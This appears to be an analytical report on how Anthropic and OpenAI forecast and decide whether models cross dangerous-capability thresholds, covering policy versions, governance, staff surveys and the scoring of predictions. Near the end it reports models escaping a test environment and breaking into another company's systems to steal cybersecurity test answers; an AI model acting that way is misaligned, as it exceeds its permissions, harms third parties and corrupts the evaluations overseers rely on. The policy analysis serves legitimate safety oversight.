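Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The critic disputed this, quoting an earlier report on Claude 3 in which Anthropic's evaluators expected that they had "substantially under-elicited" the model. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across them. The critic accepted this for the latest round. The defence is reasonable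 for a weak model, but it depends on knowing roughly how far the model is from the threshold.

The last shortfall was in a domain that Anthropic did not name, where staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. The company said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

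This was the most serious of the four shortfalls, because more diligent staff could have met the deadline or added the missing prompts, but nobody knew how to make the missing measurement. Anthropic deserves credit for finding the problem and publishing it, but it also judged for itself that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

### The forecasting clause

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and dropped the 6x buffer. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to determine precisely how large a buffer it needed. The replacement system lasted, with small changes, until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

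Under the new system, staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if it showed a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The second condition was based on time because Anthropic had no good way to measure those improvements. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order comprehensive testing at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing. Anthropic kept the same trigger in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

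In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that frontier models' effective compute grew by an average of about 35x a year from 2018 to 2024: 4.2x from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and, by an informal estimate, 3x from improvements after training. At that rate, effective compute grows by 35^(1/4), or about 2.4x, in three months and by √35, or about 5.9x, in six. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six at the same time as it dropped the fixed 6x buffer meant to cover that interval. Six months of average growth would have nearly equalled that buffer. Computing power and algorithms alone grow by only about 3.4x in six months, so they would not have reached the 4x trigger for testing.

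Anthropic replaced the margin with a required forecast. For a comprehensive assessment, staff had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the dangerous skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit useful results. They also had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the results before the next round of comprehensive testing. According to a footnote Anthropic introduced in version 2.0, these forecasts would cover how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks next time. The company would try to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet reliable enough to serve the buffer's purpose.

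The clause was still promising as a forecasting exercise, because a question about scores on the same tasks at the next round is much easier to resolve than one about whether a model will reach a safety level. Anthropic could have recorded a probability or a range each time and calculated its errors six months later. But the clause did not call for numbers or scoring, and Anthropic has not published a set of these forecasts with their results.

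The policy also kept a discretionary version of the buffer. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until the stronger protections were ready.

### When the company cannot show that a model is safe

Version 2.0 also shifted the burden of proof by requiring staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 protections, and check that the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic expected that it might have to protect models this way for a substantial period while nobody could show that they were close to the threshold.

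This rule partly replaces a forecast because it sets out what the company does when nobody knows whether a model has the ability in question. It also gives people little reason to shade an estimate to just below a trigger. Anyone who wants to release the model without extra protections must produce evidence that it lacks the ability, which colleagues can examine.

However, the policy used the word "sufficiently", so somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in February 2025, reports mixed results. On a long virology exercise, a score below 50% would have helped rule out ASL-3 and a score above 80% would have pointed toward it. The model scored 69.7%, which was inconclusive. In another test, people had 12 hours to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as those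 without it, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as the limit of acceptable risk. None of them produced a convincing plan free of critical failures. Anthropic weighed the results together and kept the model at ASL-2. That was a defensible reading of the evidence, but a stricter judge could have taken the virology result as a failure to rule out the danger.

The rule still required some forecasting. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques improved in surprising ways, so they had to decide which improvements would be surprising. Anthropic included this headroom for later improvements because an outsider might steal a model, or modify it through the company's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. It said these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

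The burden of proof also did not stop Anthropic from changing what the protections had to achieve. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it had to meet later that month when it first released a model under ASL-3. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to request access to systems that process model weights. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

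### Who could overrule whom

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the Capability Report, which presented the evidence, argued that the models were far enough from the threshold and made recommendations about deployment. The Alignment Stress Testing team then criticized the report. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two teams argued over several rounds. The Red Team also tested six versions of the model and gave decision-makers the highest score from any version, which made it harder to reach a reassuring answer by testing a weak one.

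Both teams' documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who made the final decisions on thresholds and deployment. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust first, but the policy did not require either body to approve it. The critique described the procedure as little more than "CEO and RSO decide" and argued for strong outside auditing. That understates the internal review but is accurate about the final decision, because the stress-testing team could argue against a conclusion but could not block it.

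The first version of the policy required the board to approve changes to the evaluations. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 2.0 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That probably improved the tests, but it removed a check on anyone tempted to choose easier ones.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposed changes to the policy, resolved its ambiguities and reviewed major contracts for consistency with it. The contract review is a useful safeguard because a contract can commit the company to a release before anyone has tested the model. But it meant that the same officer handled both commercial commitments and the evidence that might disrupt them. Anthropic also promised a roughly annual third-party review, but this covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that staff had made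 a forecast without assessing its quality.

### The prediction of February 2025

Anthropic published one prediction about which safeguards a coming model would need. Based on its recent weapons-related tests, it wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that there was a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", but it didn't give a number.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports that Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and that several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic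 had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model under ASL-3. It released Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under ASL-2.

Whether the prediction came true depends on how one reads it. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, but it had not found that the model was dangerous enough to require it. Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, and either model could count as the "next" one. A stated probability of 70% would have given Anthropic a Brier score of 0.09 if being unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 counted, and 0.49 if only a confirmed threshold crossing did. Together, "substantial probability" and "may" would have been compatible with almost any outcome.

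The prediction was much more successful as a warning. Anthropic had a commercial interest in an easy release, but its staff said publicly that the next model might need costly safeguards, and the company prepared them in time. The preparation also made it easier to admit doubt about Opus 4, because the launch no longer depended on resolving that doubt.

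## Anthropic's threshold decisions and the end of its pause commitment

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having found that the model needed them. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to test this further, but in February 2026 it described the results as still ambiguous. That month, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's policy, wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

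Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. A slow trial could reduce the uncertainty, but more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Nobody can score even a neutral forecaster's prediction that the next model will cross the threshold if the company can't tell, nine months later, whether the last one did.

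In May 2025 Anthropic could act without determining whether its model had crossed the threshold because the protections were practical to put in place. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller systems that screen what users ask and what the model writes. Karnofsky credited the policy with getting many busy teams to cooperate on the classifiers, though he was unsure that the result justified the effort. The policy's protections for higher thresholds would have been far more demanding.

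### Ruling out the AI research threshold

A model would cross the next AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had noted the same growing difficulty with Claude Opus 4.5 and had therefore promised, when it launched that model, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It now published the report for Opus 4.6. As with ASL-3, Anthropic did much of the work that a crossing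 would have required without deciding that one had occurred, which made an error in the ruling less dangerous. The company abolished the threshold two weeks later.

The decision on Claude Mythos Preview in April was harder still. According to *Section 1* of a public summary of the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend, which is one of the signs the new threshold was designed to detect. Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by human researchers rather than to AI, according to *Section 2* of the same summary. That may be right, but those researchers were using AI themselves, and outsiders have little means of determining how much each contributed.

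### What a survey of employees can show

For both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used surveys of its own staff as evidence. A survey suits a threshold about replacing researchers better than many benchmarks, because people who work with a model every day see it lose track of a long project or repeat a failed experiment. A test lasting a few hours may never reveal these failures. Staff also use internal tools that outsiders don't have.

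However, such surveys tend to be small. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and all 20 say no. If they are a random sample of a large staff, up to 14% of their colleagues might still say yes, at 95% confidence. Colleagues also share tools and impressions, so even a unanimous staff could be wrong, and their 20 answers carry less information than 20 independent ones.

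Respondents may also interpret the question differently, with one picturing the model as it is today and another picturing it after three months of work on its tools. Follow-up questions can clear this up, but they can also bias the result. If the company questions only those who said yes, it will correct mistaken yeses but not mistaken noes. A researcher who learns that her answer could delay a launch may decide that she meant something milder. The company could guard against these biases by questioning people who gave either answer and publishing the results from before and after the follow-up.

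Employees know what a yes would lead to, and they may own shares in the company. If several researchers with a stake in the release still say that the model could replace a colleague, their answer deserves to be taken seriously because it goes against their own interest. A unanimous no is weaker evidence, particularly if the respondents answered under their own names to a team preparing the launch.

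### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. His account, published with the new policy in February 2026, is the most direct public description from inside a frontier lab of pressure on threshold decisions.

The pressure came from the two highest thresholds. CBRN-4 concerned substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and AI R&D-5 concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross both within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing the model once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for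 years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Everyone involved therefore knew that declaring a model over either line could do the company extreme damage. Karnofsky also thought it would bring little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the company were not in that position.

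Karnofsky's statement is good evidence that the pressure existed, because he was close to the decisions and a company gains nothing by having a senior adviser say that its risk assessments were under pressure. But he was arguing for a change he had sought since February 2025, and the pressure was one of his main reasons for it. He also has a personal stake in the company, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

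His testimony is much weaker evidence that the pressure did no harm. People are poor judges of their own bias, and he could not observe what the same staff would have decided with nothing at stake. He did not identify which rulings were close. Even if no call was unreasonable, as he claims, the calls could still have leaned consistently in one direction. Suppose the evidence on each of five models would let a reasonable person put the chance of a crossing anywhere between 20% and 60%, and the company settles near 20% every time. Each ruling would be defensible, but if the true chance were 40%, the company would expect one crossing in five models when it should expect two. An outsider could detect this only by comparing many rulings with reliable answers, which usually don't exist in the zone of ambiguity.

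### How version 3.0 lowered the cost of an honest answer

A company can relieve this pressure by giving the decision to people with no stake in the outcome, or by making less depend on the decision. Anthropic did the latter. Karnofsky argued that staff would find it easier to be honest about risk once certain conclusions no longer carried excessive self-imposed penalties. He probably would not have accepted an independent judge instead, because he thought the pause itself was a bad idea, and a neutral ruling would have made it harder to avoid.

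Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced it on 24 February. The table shows the main changes, including small revisions up to July.

| | Before February 2026 | Under version 3 |
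|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or deployment | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic may pause if it chooses |
| More capable future models | Higher AI Safety Levels, largely undefined | Recommendations to the whole industry |
| Security against state-backed theft | Expected at the higher levels | An industry recommendation, with research projects at Anthropic |
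| Published risk assessment | Mainly reports on particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some models used only internally |
| Future safety work | Whatever the next level would require | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. In the Risk Reports, it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it has promised to disclose when a model poses significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The Roadmap is meant to keep pressure on the company to improve safeguards now that missing a target no longer stops a launch.

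The remaining promises to delay require a new kind of forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

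Both promises depend on what Anthropic believes about competitors' unreleased models, which it cannot see, and it admits that it will often lack the information. The old policy required staff to treat a model as dangerous if they could not show it was safe, but these promises require a delay only when Anthropic has clear evidence about competitors. An executive who would rather not delay can therefore avoid it by being unsure how far behind competitors are, without having to underestimate Anthropic's own model.

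The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision, but they now inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly after approving a Risk Report, rather than before going ahead. A report that relies on comparisons with other developers needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic concludes that risk across the industry is high. This check is useful, but it gives executives a small new reason to conclude that absolute risk is low, since they then need no one else's approval.

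### The objections and the replies

Many critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. They recalled employees describing the policy as a firm commitment to pause, and some people had apparently chosen jobs partly on that basis. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

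GovAI traced the escape clause through the earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 extended it to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not invoke the clause in 2026. It wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful companies went ahead, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

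Karnofsky did not want to wait until the old rules became inconvenient before dropping them. He thought they were already distorting the company's work every day, and that waiting would send other developers a worse message. GovAI also preferred an open change to using the clause later, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. These are good reasons to change the policy early, but they do not fully answer the complaint about the promise. People value a commitment to pause mainly for the times when the company would rather not pause, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment when its leaders expected to face such a time within two years.

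A second objection is that Anthropic gave up its most convincing way to warn of danger. GovAI argued that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but still justified a release would have much less effect. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

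Karnofsky replied that the zone of ambiguity would make a pause ineffective as a warning. Anthropic would have to pause when it could no longer show that risk was low, which might be long before it could persuade anyone else that risk was high. He expected outsiders to see the company as alarmist and rivals to take advantage. GovAI was less concerned than other critics about the end of the commitment, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

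Nine months later, in November, Anthropic paused releases, as Eadicicco reported. The April 2026 version of its policy had made explicit that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and the November pause shows that a company can stop releases without a rule that forces it to. But the pause was much narrower than the old policy would have required, because it covered releases and not development. Amodei wrote that month that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down. A voluntary pause also gives outsiders little basis for predicting the next one, because they can't check whether its conditions have been met.

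GovAI's third concern was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to withhold from the public. One of the first goals it completed illustrates the problem. In February 2026 the company aimed to find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find such flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal was specific and the company met it early, which never happened under the old, undefined safety levels. But Anthropic measured its success with a report in which it judged whether its own findings were more substantial than the outsiders'.

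Karnofsky conceded that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to write a good Risk Report or Roadmap. He hoped that outsiders would compare what different companies published and that this would improve quality. He called outside review valuable but still experimental, which was why Anthropic had made it compulsory only at a very high level of capability. GovAI thought the company could have promised more with little added burden, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. On balance, GovAI came to see the new policy more favourably than at first, because it preferred honesty about the company's limits to commitments the company would not keep.

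### How the thresholds changed during 2026

Lower stakes do not help much if the threshold is unclear, and Anthropic changed both of its most important thresholds during the year. It changed the AI research threshold three times in five months. In February it dropped the test of replacing an entry-level researcher and kept only the higher bar, which was compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April it explained that this meant overall AI progress, not researcher productivity, which could double without doubling progress.

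The July version deals with a harder case. Let r be the current rate of progress, b the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and m the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. A model or trend can meet this part of the threshold only if

r ≥ 2 × max(b, m)

Suppose that m is 1, and that a chip shortage would have cut this year's progress to 0.5 (b), but AI tools keep it at 1 (r). Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not met because r is no higher than m. Anthropic excluded this case because progress might just continue at a steady pace, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

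The reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic published it in the changelog, where it also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". However, a company in this example would already depend on AI for half of its progress, and some readers would want to know that even if the pace were steady. The timing was also awkward, because the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August Risk Report.

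Anthropic reworded CB-2, its higher biology threshold, on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Under Anthropic's definitions, a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, the world might have hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Staff should compare what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023. This fixed baseline is an improvement because staff could miss a series of small gains if they compared each model only with the one before.

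Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, but its next decision suggests that the change mattered. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, while stating that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would point toward a crossing under a threshold about helping expert teams, but not necessarily under one about replacing rare experts.

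### The biology rulings from June to November

Anthropic described the June decision as much less clear than those on earlier models. In September it reached its ruling on Claude Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and gave the public version the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic had introduced protections for both biology thresholds although it considered only the lower one crossed. The paper proposes a series of warning levels between the two, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed. More levels would give forecasters more questions to answer, and less would depend on each answer, but someone would still have to decide when a model had removed an obstacle.

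The decisions also depend heavily on a few human experts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of Anthropic's case for that model rested on weaknesses the model showed in exercises with human testers. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May. Expert exercises measure the real danger better than multiple-choice questions do, but they are slow to repeat, and their results depend on what the experts count as a good idea.

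In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. Part of Anthropic's confidence comes from the trend across models, which is least informative about sudden jumps. Anthropic can test for a jump only after it has trained the model, and by then its staff may already be using it.

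### The AI research threshold in November

Anthropic ruled in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not meet the test of dramatic acceleration. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, while calling the assessment uncertain. Mowshowitz was much less satisfied with this conclusion than with the biology ruling, and titled that part of his commentary "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

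Anthropic's stock-market filings changed faster than its system cards, and Zinner compared three versions of the same paragraph in them. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it filed an amendment declaring the threshold met on the basis of future models, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or give the size or date of the acceleration it expected, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

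This is the closest thing so far to a test of Karnofsky's remedy. By his account, such a declaration could have forced a years-long pause under the old policy. Under the new one, it mostly called for projects that Anthropic had already planned. The company had finished one of them, the search for ways around its own safeguards, five weeks earlier. It made the declaration while preparing to sell shares to the public.

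The reduced consequences may have helped, but there are other explanations. AI was contributing more to research by November than it had been in February, and METR had published its doubts about the earlier ruling five days before. Investors can also sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, whereas Anthropic could revise its safety policy with its board's agreement. If the legal risk made the difference, Anthropic gave the more candid answer because it faced a penalty for understating the capability, which neither version of the policy contained.

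## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: who forecasts and who decides

Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts. OpenAI went further in December 2023 and made forecasting the job of its Preparedness team. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, OpenAI told the team to test models, forecast changes in risk and give early warning of them (OpenAI, 2023). It wanted forecasts because some protections, such as security against theft, take so long to build that a company has to start before it needs them.

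If staff forecast that a model would reach "high" risk, OpenAI had to harden its security by the time the model got there, and could not deploy the model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "medium". A forecast of "critical" risk put a similar condition on further development. The team had to report every month to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company. A forecaster who reports regularly to the board is harder to silence than one whose warnings go through the chief executive, although the leadership could make the reports less frequent. OpenAI did not ask the team to give probabilities or to score its old forecasts.

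The company replaced this version in April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts | The Preparedness team | No named team |
| Regular reporting | Monthly, to SAG, leadership and the board | A report to SAG on each model before deployment |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and at some checkpoints |
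| Outside checks | Independent audits of evaluations and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and finds it feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Given low priority |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff still use forecasts to decide whether to examine an unfinished model. A model they expect to reach the Critical level needs extra protection during development, and the company promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. But the framework doesn't assign anyone to make these forecasts or require anyone to send them to the board. Its changelog lists twelve changes, including the lower priority for drills, but omits the removal of the forecasting duty.

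OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. This makes forecasts from training compute less useful, which gave OpenAI a reason to rely more on tests. Its new automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Choosing the score first gives some of the protection of a registered prediction, though OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can still weigh the result against other evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, called the new structure more sensible than the old one but argued that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

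### From a test result to a release

The staff who run the automated tests on a new model write a Capabilities Report and send it to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, SAG also reads a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

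SAG cannot stop a release. Its recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including how much risk to accept, and can do so without SAG. It also appoints SAG's members and chair, and the chair makes the group's final decisions. In 2023 OpenAI said that leadership would consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework omits this promise.

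The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. Only the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course, and a release does not need the board's prior approval. OpenAI has dropped a promise to send the board the relevant documents without being asked.

This gives the company several chances to catch a mistake, but fewer than you might expect from the number of bodies. Suppose that SAG, leadership and the committee would each independently miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if they all rely on the same Capabilities Report, and the report is misleading in a way no reader can detect for 5% of dangerous models, the chance of missing the danger rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. These figures are invented, but they show why adding readers does little to make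 up for a weak test. SAG may ask outside experts for their opinion of the evidence, which would help, but it does not have to.

In 2026 it also became unclear who was doing the team's original work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers. Specialists may well forecast their own subjects better than a general team would, but the monthly report of 2023 also required somebody to combine the subjects. OpenAI has often reorganised its safety work. According to The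 Next Web, it closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

### The public warnings of 2025

OpenAI had no formal duty to forecast, but it made two notable predictions about its own models in 2025. In June it said it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. Under its framework, a model reaches that level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In December it warned about cybersecurity, where a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking problems) had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It said it would plan and test as though each new model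 could reach High.

The biology warning came true within a month, at least in practice. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but preferred to be cautious.

About a week after the cybersecurity warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, and judged that it had not reached High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, the company treated the next one, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, again as a precaution.

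Both warnings were useful because safeguards were ready when OpenAI decided it needed them, but they are much weaker evidence of forecasting skill. Neither gave a date or a probability, and when scores almost triple in three months, it is fairly safe to predict that some later model will cross a threshold. It would have been harder to predict whether the very next model would cross it, which happened after the June warning but not after the December one. A forecaster who had said 80% both times would have an average Brier score of (0.04 + 0.64)/2, or 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% each time. OpenAI's warnings were too loosely worded to be scored this way, and two questions would be far too few to judge a forecaster anyway.

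OpenAI also faced the problem that Anthropic met with Claude Opus 4. It predicted that its models would reach High capability, then treated them as High without establishing that they had. The prediction was accurate about how OpenAI would treat the models, but it remained unknown whether they had reached that level.

### Why a company might predict danger

OpenAI gave up little by publicly warning that a product might soon help people make weapons, even though such a warning seems to go against a company's interest. A High finding required safeguards before launch but did not stop the launch, and OpenAI could build the safeguards while it trained the model. The warning also set a deadline for the teams that had to cooperate and prepared customers for a product that would sometimes refuse harmless requests. If something went wrong later, nobody could accuse the company of having hidden the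 danger.

Such a warning also serves a lab's commercial interest in predicting strong models, so an alarming prediction is not necessarily a reluctant one. A forecast is easier to believe if it would hurt the company no matter which audience heard it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, describes the precautionary approach as a general practice. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. Like Anthropic's rule, this practice gives managers less to gain from denying that a model needs the safeguards, especially once the company has built them for an earlier model.

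A company that accepts a High finding may still be tempted to deny that certain duties follow from it, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework lists three kinds of protection for a model that is High in cybersecurity: security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The last of these applies when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that safety experts complained in February that OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, which this one had not demonstrated.

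The text gives some support to both sides. The entry for this threshold uses the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. The critics' reading fits the list better, while OpenAI's explains why the safeguard is there. OpenAI settled the question for itself after it had a model to release, which is what matters for the honesty of predictions.

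### Astra and the Critical threshold

The temptation should be greatest at the Critical level, because OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

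Outsiders raised the question of Critical capability before OpenAI did. In July 2026, OpenAI's newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several experts told Nolan that this looked like Critical capability. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but noted that the phrase about all severity levels left room for dispute. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold.

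Two weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

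The final ruling followed on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These results are far more direct evidence than a score on a substitute task.

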